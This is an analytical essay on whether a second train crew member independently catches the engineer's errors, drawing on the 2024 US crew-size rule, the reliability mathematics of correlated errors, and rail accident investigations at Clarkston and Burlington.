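# Is a Second Qualified Person on an Automated Train an Independent Check?

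## The second crew member, the automation and the two-person rule

A freight train in the United States usually carries a crew of two, a locomotive engineer and a conductor. The engineer, whom most other countries call the driver, operates the train. The conductor is in charge and usually rides in the cab beside the engineer. Since June 2024 a federal regulation has made two crew members the default on most US trains, with a list of exceptions. Its supporters point out that a second person can set hand brakes, help after a collision, or stop the train if the engineer collapses. They also argue that a second qualified person will catch the first one's mistakes.

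The argument about mistakes depends on how independent the second person is. A check is independent if it is no more likely to miss an error when the first operator has made that error than it is in general. Two people who trained at the same railroad, work the same shift, read the same screens and look out at the same track may not meet that standard, because a condition that misleads one may also mislead the other.

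### Checking the engineer and lending a hand

US train crews shrank from around five members in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit on the two-person regulation. The engineer now does nearly everything that controls the train's movement. The conductor leads the crew, manages the consist (the cars that make up the train), deals with dispatchers and others outside the cab, and handles unusual situations such as mechanical trouble.

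The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which oversees railroad safety, published the regulation and its reasons for it in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). According to the FRA, the engineer interprets signals, train orders and operating rules under the conductor's supervision. Much of that supervision is checking, and the railroads' own rulebooks set out what it involves. At Union Pacific, one of the largest freight railroads, crew members must call out to each other the name of each signal that affects their train as soon as they can see or hear it. The conductor must also remind the engineer when the train is approaching certain restrictions. The FRA adds that a conductor on board watches for dangers along the line and monitors the engineer's alertness.

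Crews follow a similar routine for orders from the dispatcher. A "mandatory directive" is an instruction that authorizes or restricts a train's movement, and when it comes by radio the crew reads it back. The agency values the read-back because it makes the crew read the order and think about what it means for the train at that moment. An engineer with almost 20 years at Union Pacific told a public hearing in December 2022 that the two crew members also go through their paperwork together, including slow orders and temporary restrictions. The engineer said that one person working alone could overlook something a second person would have caught.

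Railroads hold conductors to these duties. Union Pacific told the Federal Railroad Administration that it had revoked the certification of about 252 conductors in 2021 and 2022 for breaking operating rules. The figure does not separate conductors who let an engineer's error pass from those who made their own, so it is evidence that conductors are held responsible but little evidence of how well they check engineers.

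A second person also helps with the physical work. Someone has to tighten hand brakes before a crew leaves a train standing, throw switches that have no remote control, and walk back along the cars when something breaks. One commenter on the rule, who had worked as both conductor and engineer, had replaced three broken knuckles (the hinged part of a coupler), each of which took 30 to 45 minutes. Another described a stopped train that blocked a town's crossings for at least 15 minutes while an ambulance waited, until the dispatcher asked the crew to split the train. A third, a conductor, ran back after a collision with a delivery truck and helped pull the unconscious driver out before the truck caught fire.

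Independence hardly matters for tasks such as tightening a brake, which a conductor can do even if they would have misread the same signal as the engineer. Someone can therefore think a second crew member is well worth having and still doubt that the person is a good check on errors.

In some cases, the second crew member both checks what the engineer has seen and does something the engineer cannot do from the controls. The president of SMART-TD, the union that represents most conductors, told the hearing that when he was an engineer on a coal train, his conductor warned him of a small child on the track. When the horn and bell had no effect, the conductor climbed out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved until the child moved.

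The distinction also explains a dispute over "ground-based" conductors. Union Pacific proposed to replace conductors on trains with "expeditors", employees in trucks who would each look after the trains in one area. It described the conductor's job as mostly preparing a train for departure and occasionally fixing minor mechanical problems. If that is the job, a person in a truck may do it as well, at least where a road runs beside the track. The Federal Railroad Administration objected that such an employee would not call signals, remind the engineer of restrictions or notice drowsiness. Norfolk Southern, another large freight railroad, argued instead that automatic train protection had already taken over the conductor's role. The agency's list establishes what conductors are supposed to do but not how often they catch errors in practice, and the two sides disagree about whether any data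 settle that question.

### Qualified for what?

US law does not require the "two qualified people" on a train to be qualified for the same job. Engineers are certified under a federal regulation dating from 1991 and conductors under a separate one from 2011, and a conductor's certificate does not entitle its holder to run a locomotive. When a railroad assigns only one person to a train, that person must hold both certificates because they have to perform both sets of duties.

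US railroads commonly draw their engineers from among their conductors, and several people who commented on the rule had worked in both jobs. An engineer has therefore often been a conductor, but a conductor may never have driven a train. This makes the check a little odd, since the person checking will often know less about the task than the person doing it. A conductor can see that a signal is red without knowing how to drive. It is harder to judge whether the engineer has begun to brake early enough for a heavy train on a downhill grade, and a conductor who has never braked such a train may hesitate to speak up.

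A few railroads pair people with matching qualifications. The Sonoma-Marin Area Rail Transit District, a publicly owned 95-mile railroad in California, told the Federal Railroad Administration that every member of its freight crews is qualified as both engineer and conductor. The same is usually true of its passenger crews, although the second person is occasionally qualified only as a conductor. This arrangement comes closest, of those described to the agency, to the ordinary meaning of a second qualified person. The shared qualifications should make the second person better at judging the first one's driving, but they may also make the two more alike in what they expect and overlook.

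The 2024 rule does not require the second crew member to be a certified conductor. It requires a locomotive engineer and one additional crew member, who the agency says will "typically" be a conductor. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, asked the agency to make a certified conductor mandatory, but the agency did not. The separate certification rules still apply, so a train needs someone qualified to act as its conductor. But the 2024 rule's definitions allow the engineer to also be the assigned conductor, so the second crew member could hold neither certificate.

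The engineers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), reads the rule the same way. After the 2026 ruling, it called on Congress to pass a law requiring a certified engineer and a certified conductor. Its president, Mark Wallace, distinguished between "protecting a number and protecting the qualified professionals who perform the work."

The rule does set some limits on who counts. A crew member must have duties connected with the movement of the train and must be subject to the railroad's operating rules and its program of tests. The Federal Railroad Administration refused to widen the definition to cover the on-board staff whom commuter lines in Denver and Utah use as their second person, because those employees typically take no part in moving the train. (It let both operations continue under an exception for existing passenger services.)

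The rule also does not require the second person to sit in the cab. Both crew members have to travel with the train and be able to communicate directly, but the agency turned down a request to put both in the leading locomotive because some passenger cabs are too small and it feared that railroads would end up needing a third person. On an ordinary passenger train, the engineer is alone at the front while the conductor rides with the passengers, and the rule treats this as a two-person crew. The conductor cannot call out a signal that only the engineer can see, so a train can comply with the rule even when nobody is in a position to check the engineer's view of the track.

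### The automation in the cab

Freight crews also work with machines that do some of the checking, and increasingly some of the driving. The simplest is the alerter, which monitors whether the engineer is moving certain controls. If nothing changes for a set interval, it gives off lights and sounds. If the engineer still doesn't move a control or press the reset, it brakes the train to a stop. The federal standard sets the interval at 110 to 130 seconds for speeds below 20 mph. A train going just under 20 mph covers about two-thirds of a mile in that time.

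An alerter protects against an engineer who is asleep, ill or dead, but not one who is awake and mistaken, because any movement of the controls resets the timer, whether the movement was right or wrong. The Federal Railroad Administration requires an alerter on most trains that run with a single crew member, reasoning that it can do what a second person would do if the engineer became incapacitated. This is the only part of the conductor's monitoring that the rule treats as replaceable by a machine.

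Positive train control (PTC) uses an onboard computer to compare the train's position and speed with a stored description of the line and with the movement authorities and restrictions in force. If the train is on course to break a limit, the system warns the crew, then applies the brakes if nobody slows the train in time. It is meant to prevent certain collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, and unauthorized entries into work zones. Before the train enters a work zone, for instance, the engineer must confirm on the screen that the worker in charge has given permission.

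PTC has limits that bear on the case for a second person. As of September 2023, it covered about 58,787 route miles, or 42 percent of the US network. BNSF, Norfolk Southern and Amtrak all had unplanned outages that year. The system cannot detect a washout, a rockslide or a car on a crossing. It also does not always stop a train moving at restricted speed, a slow speed at which the engineer must be ready to stop short of other equipment or a wrongly set switch. PTC also depends on the data people enter. A SMART-TD member testified that it had once let his crew run a train although nobody had entered the number of axles. He presented this as a weakness of the technology, but the people on board seem to have missed the omission too.

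Energy management systems work the throttle, and sometimes the brakes, to save fuel while the engineer supervises. The Federal Railroad Administration compares these systems, when joined to PTC, to a car's cruise control. BLET and SMART-TD complained that the systems don't account for bad weather or other poor conditions, and that the engineer may therefore have to drive by hand.

An international scale, devised for urban transit, sorts such arrangements into grades of automation.

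| Grade | Who or what drives | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight, with no automatic protection | Driver |
| 1 | A driver, with a system that brakes if the train breaks a limit | Driver |
| 2 | The system accelerates and brakes; the driver supervises and takes over when needed | Driver in the cab |
| 3 | The system | An attendant, who need not be at the front |
| 4 | The system | None required |

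A US freight train with PTC alone is at about grade 1. Engaging an energy management system moves it toward grade 2, but it matches that grade only loosely because the software does not handle every situation and the engineer must often take back control. US main-line freight trains are partly automated but not driverless. Fully autonomous freight trains exist, and the agency cites a mining company's line in Western Australia. However, when the agency issued the rule, no US railroad had sought to adopt that system or shown that it had one reliable enough for the complexity of its own operations.

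Partial automation changes what both people in the cab do. When an engineer drives by hand, the conductor can watch them respond to signals. Once software controls the throttle, the engineer watches the software and intervenes if it goes wrong. The conductor then watches the same software, along with an engineer who may do nothing visible for long stretches. A failure to intervene is harder to notice than a wrong action, because an engineer who is following the screen closely can look much the same as one who has stopped paying attention.

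More screens also mean more distraction. The unions described engineers toggling between displays to find the directive a dispatcher had just mentioned, and one conductor described having to follow three computer screens as well as the track ahead. In an earlier rulemaking on PTC, the Federal Railroad Administration reported that its own staff had seen engineers run past the limits of their authority while busy answering PTC prompts. The agency thinks the conductor can help by handling the prompts while the engineer watches the track. This is sensible, but it divides the work more than it provides a check. Each relies on the other's half of the work, and a second person sees a mistake only if one of them also looks at what the other is doing.

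### Two displays, one source

Since 2010, federal PTC regulations have required railroads to arrange the equipment so that every crew member with duties in the locomotive can receive the same information, displayed in the same way, and carry out any functions those duties require. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade group of the major freight railroads, questioned whether a conductor needed a display at all. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that safety would suffer if a freight conductor lacked the same information as the engineer in the same format, because PTC was "an imperfect technology fed by databases that can be corrupted."

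Showing the conductor the same display as the engineer protects well against slips by one person, such as a misread number, a forgotten restriction, or a prompt that the engineer has acknowledged out of habit. A conductor who cannot see the speed limit on the screen cannot notice that the engineer has misread it. A common format also lets the two compare notes without translating between displays, which may decide whether a warning comes in time when they have only seconds.

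It protects much less well against the danger the agency itself named. Suppose a clerk enters a temporary limit of 25 mph as 52. Both displays then show 52, and a conductor who looks over to verify the engineer's speed finds that everything agrees. Safety engineers call the wrong entry a common cause, a single condition that makes both checkers fail. Later in the same document, the agency describes a second crew member as a backup who can confirm that electronic directives are accurate. A second person can do that only by comparing the display with another source, such as a paper bulletin, a trackside sign, a conversation with the dispatcher or a memory of yesterday's trip. A conductor who has such a source may catch the error, but one who only looks at the same data again probably will not.

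The radio read-back helps somewhat here, because people speak the order aloud and hear it again before anyone acts on it. Railroads have argued that the engineer could acknowledge an electronic directive by pressing a button, and the agency has answered that pressing a button doesn't show that the engineer understood the directive. But as displays replace paper and speech, the crew loses some of the other sources it could check the screen against.

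This doesn't make the requirement a mistake. A conductor without a display would depend less on the shared database but would also be less able to check anything to do with PTC.

### From the 2016 proposal to the 2026 ruling

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The disaster led the FRA to ask an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others to study crew size, but the committee's working group reached no consensus. In March 2016 the agency proposed requiring two crew members on most trains, with exceptions for operations it did not believe posed significant risks.

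The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2019, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe. It also declared that its decision overrode state laws on minimum crew size. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit recounts that the Ninth Circuit judges regarded the withdrawal as in effect a nationwide one-person rule, which nobody could have foreseen from the 2016 proposal, and found that the agency had failed to address the safety concerns most commenters had raised.

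The agency began again in July 2022, this time giving more weight to research on the mental demands of train crews' work. That research had identified the loss of a second person "to notice and correct errors" as a concern. The agency received about 13,500 comments, more than 98 percent of them in favor, though it estimated that over half of those from individuals were form letters. It published the final rule in April 2024, effective June 10.

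The Federal Railroad Administration's rule requires two crew members by default, with two main exceptions. Smaller freight railroads may continue one-person operations that were at least two years old, or start new ones that don't carry certain hazardous cargoes, if they notify the agency and meet conditions on alerters, communication and emergencies. The largest railroads, and smaller ones that want to start carrying those cargoes with one person, must submit a risk assessment, go through a public comment period and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with a crew of two. To make that comparison, a railroad has to judge what the second person contributes, including catching errors. The agency estimated the rule's cost at about $6.6 million over ten years and said that it lacked the data to quantify the benefits.

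Six railroads and two trade associations sued, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their challenges by two votes to one. According to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented and would have struck the rule down because the agency had not adequately explained its change of position or considered the cost. BLET took the decision as confirmation that a second crew member provides redundancy, including the ability to identify and correct errors. The court applied a test it calls "exceedingly deferential", which requires only that an agency consider the relevant issues and explain itself reasonably, so the judges did not have to decide how often conductors catch engineers' errors.

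After the ruling, the two trade associations told reporters they were considering their options. The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case was November 9, but a request for rehearing or an extension would move it later, and no further court step seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Crew size also remains in dispute at the railroads. *Wheeling & Lake Erie railroad workers carry out nine-hour strike* (2026), a strongly pro-labor account from the World Socialist Web Site, reports that workers at that regional railroad walked out in November over crew reductions, after managers had put supervisors in charge of trains while qualified and rested union members were available.

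## How shared causes of error weaken a second check

How often a conductor catches an engineer's mistakes depends partly on how careful the conductor is and on whether the two tend to make mistakes at the same moments. Reliability analysts in nuclear power and computing worked out the math of shared errors in the 1980s, and most of it applies to a train crew.

### The chance that both people miss

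Suppose a train is approaching a temporary speed restriction, and the engineer forgets such restrictions with probability p. The conductor, working alone, would forget them equally often. If their errors are independent, both forget with probability p². With p = 0.01, that is 1 time in 10,000, a hundredth as often as one person would.

To allow for shared errors, score each person 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and call the correlation between the two scores ρ (rho). A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here the covariance is the chance that both miss minus p², and each standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p). So:

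ρ = (chance that both miss − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

and therefore:

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the independent estimate and the second is the addition from shared errors. With p = 0.01, a correlation of 0 gives 1 joint miss in 10,000, a correlation of 0.1 gives about 11, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 50. Even a correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would call weak, makes joint misses about eleven times as common, because p² is so small that the addition from a little shared error is much larger.

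Dividing by p gives the chance that the conductor misses an error the engineer has already made, which is p + ρ(1 − p). The catch rate, the share of the engineer's errors that the conductor notices and gets corrected in time, is therefore (1 − p)(1 − ρ). That is 99 percent with no correlation, 89 percent at a correlation of 0.1 and just under 50 percent at 0.5. These are upper limits, since a conductor who notices an error may say nothing, and an engineer may not listen.

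The formula also helps in deciding what to improve. At a correlation of 0.5, training that halved both people's error rates would only halve the joint misses, from about 50 to about 25 in 10,000. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 without changing the error rates would lower the joint misses to 11 in 10,000.

Correlation can mislead, however, when the two people are not equally reliable. Suppose the engineer errs once in 1,000 times and the conductor misses things once in 10. Even if the conductor misses every one of the engineer's errors, which makes the check worthless, the correlation is only about 0.095. For a pair like this, the catch rate is the safer measure.

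### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, warned against multiplying human error rates as if they were independent. In their example, a worker must reopen two neighboring valves after maintenance, and either valve is enough to keep the system working. The worker forgets a given valve 1 time in 100, so simple multiplication gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgetting both. But if a worker who forgets one valve is certain to forget the one next to it, the real chance is 1 in 100, and the second valve gives no protection against forgetting.

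The final edition of the handbook, from 1983, gives analysts five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of a second failure after a first. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence and N is the failure rate of the second task on its own. For two people with the same error rate p, this becomes p + a(1 − p), which is the expression above with a in place of ρ. The handbook's degrees of dependence are therefore correlations if the two checkers are equally reliable.

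| Level | Chance of a second failure after a first | Equivalent correlation | Joint misses in 10,000 (p = 0.01) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.05 | 6 | 94% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1/7 | 15 | 85% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 49.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0% |

An analyst picks a level by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The numbers assigned to the levels also come from expert judgement. According to Yang and Park, the handbook documents no technical basis for them and recommends revising them as data come in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

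Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence, using the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimates run from about 20 to 100 percent, all above the handbook's "moderate" level. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and one of the 100 percent figures comes from a single student out of 16. The list includes only pairs with at least one such double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The estimates also concern one person's successive mistakes, which are probably more closely linked than the mistakes of two people. The results give some reason to distrust the handbook's numbers but can't replace them.

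In one of the handbook's examples, a technician forgets to put a backup diesel generator back in service once in 100 tests, and an inspector who checks straight afterwards misses the mistake once in 10. That leaves 1 unnoticed error in 1,000 tests. Swain and Guttmann had used the same 1-in-10 figure in an earlier reactor safety study, as a rough estimate that already allowed for dependence between the operator and the inspector. On that estimate, a second person cuts unnoticed errors tenfold, rather than the hundredfold that multiplying two independent 1-in-100 error rates would give.

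### Situations that are hard for everyone

People who never communicate can still fail in the same situations. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some designers of critical software wanted several teams to write the same program separately, so that the system could use the answer most versions gave. They hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

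Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers and considered what share of them would write a program that fails on a given input. Call that share the difficulty of the input, θ (theta). Now pick two programmers at random. On any one input their programs fail independently, each with chance θ, so both fail with chance θ². Across all inputs, one program fails at a rate equal to the average of θ, and both fail together at a rate equal to the average of θ². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so:

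chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, that is, if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with chance 0.4, and under another with chance 0.6. If someone picks one condition at random for both coins, each coin lands tails half the time. But the chance that both land tails is 0.26 instead of 0.25, because they share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

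The same reasoning works for crews, with situations on the line in place of inputs and qualified railroaders in place of programmers. Suppose that 99 percent of situations are easy and a qualified person gets them wrong once in 1,000 times. The other 1 percent are hard, perhaps because fog hides a signal until the last moment, and a qualified person gets those wrong nine times in ten. Each person's overall miss rate is just under 1 percent:

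0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00999

Squaring that gives about 1 joint miss in 10,000. The actual rate is:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0081

The chance that both people err is then 81 in 10,000, about 81 times the estimate that assumes independence. The second person catches only about 19 percent of the first one's errors.

The conductor in this example is careful and would catch 999 out of 1,000 errors in easy situations. But about 90 percent of the engineer's errors happen in hard situations, where the conductor catches only one in ten. A third crew member would hardly help, since that person would also miss about nine-tenths of the errors the first two had missed.

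In this example, a test could also overstate how well conductors catch mistakes. If a railroad planted mistakes at random across all situations, its conductors would catch 99 percent of them. In service they would still catch only 19 percent of the engineers' mistakes, because those are concentrated in the situations where conductors do badly.

I chose those numbers to make the effect large, and nobody knows the true spread of difficulty for train crews.

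A smaller spread would weaken the second check less. The result is an average over randomly chosen pairs, so a particular pair with different weak spots may fail together less often than independence would predict. Redundancy can still help a good deal. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, five programs voting together failed about a hundred times less often than one, though assuming independence would have predicted an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times.

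### Making the checkers different

Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that designers need not leave the differences between versions to chance. If two teams have to use different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulties, and a covariance replaces the variance:

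chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

A variance cannot be negative, but a covariance can. Two deliberately different checkers can therefore do better than independent ones, at least in principle.

If the two crew members in the example had no hard situations in common, each would still miss just under 1 percent. Joint misses would fall from 81 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100,000, and the catch rate would rise from 19 to 99.8 percent. If they shared half of their hard situations, the catch rate would be about 59 percent.

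Positive train control may complement an engineer better than a second person does, because fog and tiredness don't affect it but may affect both the engineer and a conductor. However, a conductor with a paper bulletin could do better than the system in cases that are hard for it, such as a wrong database entry.

Experiments can test whether separate work alone produces enough difference. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

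Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. In one case, programmers had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

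Separate backgrounds gave little protection against shared mistakes. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all occurred at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other people. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If railroad training works in a similar way, a well-trained crew would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be errors that both people make.

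The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions were useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 joint failures, against about 115 expected. Even so, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, because it removed mistakes that only one program made, though not those that programs shared. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

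### When one person's answer sways the other

Train crews talk all the time, unlike programs running side by side, so one person's error can lead the other to make the same one. A conductor who would have read a signal correctly alone may hear the engineer call "clear" and accept it. This differs from a common cause such as fog, which would have made the conductor misread the signal even if the engineer had said nothing.

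Eckhardt and Lee's calculation leaves out any influence of one checker on the other, because it treats the two as independent once the situation is fixed. Suppose the conductor defers to the engineer 30 percent of the time after noticing a conflict with what the engineer has just said. The catch rate then falls from 19 to about 13 percent in the example where both people find the same situations hard, and from 99.8 to about 70 percent in the version where their hard situations don't overlap. Influence can therefore undo much of the benefit of choosing a checker with different weaknesses.

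Common causes of error and one person's influence on the other need different remedies. A second source of information helps against a common cause, but it may do nothing for a conductor who defers to the engineer. To limit the engineer's influence, the conductor can commit to an answer before hearing the engineer's. Calling signals aloud makes this difficult, because whoever speaks first tells the other person what to expect. But the call may also prompt someone who was looking elsewhere to look up, so influence can also help.

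Fog and deference can produce the same correlation, so counts of joint misses don't show which problem a crew has. The handbook's single degree of dependence covers both. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model that separates them better. Analysts using older models look mainly at what two tasks have in common, while those using the 2021 model work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

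### When another person makes things worse

Under the joint-miss formula, two people can never do worse than one, because they cannot both miss an error more often than either would alone. That holds only if adding the second person does not change the first one's behavior. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear facilities. Experts had urged Congress to add guards and patrols after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Sagan argued that adding guards could make the facilities less secure.

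Sagan's first concern was what he called common-mode error. Each added guard is another defender, but also another person who might secretly help an attacker. If 1 guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance. His second concern was "social shirking", in which each guard does less because others are there to do the job. His third was overcompensation, since people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

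A train crew has rough equivalents of all three. A conductor can distract the engineer or call out a wrong signal that the engineer then believes. Each may watch less carefully because the other is watching. Psychologists have measured this effect in the laboratory and call it social loafing. Managers who count on a second person may also accept longer shifts or drop some other safeguard.

The amount of shirking that would cancel the benefit of a second person depends on the catch rate. If the second person catches a share c of errors, fewer errors get through as long as the engineer's own error rate rises by less than c/(1 − c). At a catch rate of 50 percent, the engineer would have to make twice as many errors to cancel the benefit. At 19 percent, an increase of about 23 percent is enough. A little shirking is therefore much more dangerous in a crew whose errors already overlap, because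 the second person catches fewer of them.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used Sagan's three hypotheses to build a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of them. The simulation shows that the mechanisms could outweigh the benefit of extra guards under some assumptions, but not that they do so at real plants, let alone on trains.

### What equal qualification changes

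A second person with the engineer's own qualification should be better at recognizing an error but is also more likely to share it. In a simple model, the checker catches a fraction (1 − s) × r of the engineer's mistakes, where s is the chance that the checker shares a mistake and r is the chance that a checker who doesn't share it recognizes it and speaks up. As an illustration, suppose that a conductor who has never driven shares 20 percent of the engineer's mistakes and catches half of the rest, for an overall catch rate of 40 percent. A second engineer might share 40 percent and catch 90 percent of the rest, for an overall rate of 54 percent. If the second engineer instead shared 60 percent, the rate would drop to 36 percent, and the conductor would be the better check. The two would be equally good if the second engineer shared about 56 percent.

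Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of error. Certification as an engineer would help little in reading a red signal. It should help much more in judging how a heavy train is braking on a long descent, unless both people learned the same mistaken rule of thumb for that hill. A railroad could try to avoid this by pairing engineers who trained in different places, though Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes at universities on opposite sides of the country.

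## Accidents in which the second person did not stop the error

Railroad accident investigators have described several cases in which an engineer made a serious error and a second person in the cab did nothing to stop it. Their reports give times, speeds and sight lines, which show how long the second person had to act. The investigators are less certain why that person failed to act, often because the crew died and nobody had recorded what they said.

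### Two tired people on one night shift

At 5:54 a.m. on November 15, 2001, a Canadian National freight train in Michigan rolled out of a siding, past a stop signal and into a train on the main track. The collision killed both crew members of the train on the main track and seriously injured the engineer and conductor of the other. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on it in *Collision of Two Canadian National/Illinois Central Railway Trains Near Clarkston, Michigan* (2002).

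The engineer had been qualified on that line for 27 years, and the conductor had held his job since 1980. They had come on duty at 7:30 the previous evening, more than ten hours before the collision.

They also had plenty of time. The siding was about 7,140 feet long, and the stop signal at its far end was visible along its full length. The train reached 16 mph, above the 10 mph limit, but even at that speed it needed about five minutes to cover the distance. The other train's headlight was visible for roughly the last 60 seconds. The engineer did not brake, and the train was moving at 13 mph when it hit the other train.

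The conductor had his own emergency brake valve. Investigators found no sign that he tried to use it, or that he spoke to the engineer about the speed or the signal. The railroad's rules required the two to call out signals to each other, but the engineer said they had not talked on the way to the siding or through it.

The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably incapacitated both of them, mainly because of sleep apnea. People with this condition repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep, so they wake up tired however long they spend in bed. A specialist had told the engineer in 1998 that he probably had it. His doctor had urged him several times to visit a sleep clinic, most recently about a week before the accident, but he never went. A clinic had diagnosed the conductor with severe sleep apnea in 1997. He used a breathing device at night, but nobody had tested whether its pressure was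 high enough, and he had complained of still feeling tired. His shifts were also irregular. He had been working nights, then took several days off sick, when he slept at night, and then went back to working nights.

This explanation is plausible, but the agency inferred it from the medical records, the work schedules, and the lack of any other likely cause. The engineer never said that he had fallen asleep, and he told investigators that he had seen the red signals as he entered the siding. The conductor had a head injury and remembered nothing.

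Both men had sleep apnea. The agency cites studies that found the condition to be more common among people who work irregular hours, so railroad work may make it more likely that both members of a crew have it. Both men were also working at an hour when it is hard to stay alert, near the end of the same long shift. A rested conductor would have been a much better check on this engineer than one who knew the rules better.

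The NTSB made no finding about automatic train control at Clarkston. Positive train control (PTC), which is meant to prevent collisions of this kind, would probably have stopped the train. An alerter might not have helped, because the engineer last moved the throttle about 107 seconds before the impact, and under the current federal standard the alerter would have sounded at least 110 seconds after that movement.

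Adding a third person doesn't solve the problem if that person is also tired. After two freight trains collided at Corona, California, in 1990, the agency found that the engineer of one train had been asleep and that its conductor and brakeman probably had been too. The engineer and conductor had been working the same unpredictable schedule.

A 2014 collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, closely resembled the one at Clarkston. According to investigators quoted in Progressive Railroading, the engineer and conductor of the southbound train were both likely asleep. The engineer's sleep apnea was inadequately treated, and the conductor's shifts had started at widely varying times. The NTSB again called for railroads to screen employees for sleep disorders and for rules to make their hours less erratic.

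### Three engineers and one misread signal

On February 26, 2012, a passenger train derailed at Burlington, Ontario, with three qualified locomotive engineers in the cab. All three died, and 45 other people were injured. VIA Rail, Canada's national passenger railroad, normally puts two engineers on a train, one to drive and one to sit on the left and do the conductor's job. The third engineer was a trainee, new to VIA and learning its routes.

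*Railway Investigation Report R12T0038 (Burlington)*, from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, describes a very experienced crew. The man driving had been an engineer for 28 years, his partner for 25 and the trainee for nine. The first two had each spent more than 20 years at Canadian National before moving to VIA, and they had worked together regularly for 16 months. The trainee was within a few weeks of qualifying fully and had scored 100 percent on the signal rules test. That this crew did not catch the error suggests that having a second person with equal qualifications is not enough.

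The weather was clear. A dispatcher had set the switches to take the train from track 2 to track 3, around two people repairing equipment on track 2. The crossover connecting the two tracks had a speed limit of 15 mph. There were three successive signals for the crew to slow down, but the train made a station stop between the second and the third.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
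| 3:14:42 | Passes first signal: approach the next signal at 45 mph or less | 41 |
| 3:16:23 | Passes second signal: approach the next signal at 15 mph or less | 53 |
| 3:17:19 | Stops at Aldershot station | 0 |
| 3:23:26 | Leaves the station | – |
| 3:25:22 | Engineer increases the throttle | 60 |
| 3:25:26 | Crew starts sounding the horn | 62 |
| 3:25:33 | Passes third signal: 15 mph or less through the crossover | 65 |
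| 3:25:39 | Engineer begins to reduce the throttle | 67 |
| 3:25:43 | Enters the crossover | 67 |

The third signal was in clear view for about two minutes after the train left the station. During those two minutes, another engineer could have spoken up or pulled the emergency brake. Once the train passed the signal, only ten seconds remained, probably too few to slow from 65 mph to 15. Nobody applied the emergency brake at any point.

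The TSB thought that the crew had seen the third signal and misread it. From top to bottom, its lights were red, flashing yellow and flashing green, which meant 15 mph. With the red light at the bottom, the same three lights would have allowed the train to continue at full speed. In daylight the steady red was harder to see from a distance than the flashing lights, and red lights on the signals for the neighboring tracks may also have made it blend in. Alternatively, the crew may have mistaken the signal for an ordinary clear one.

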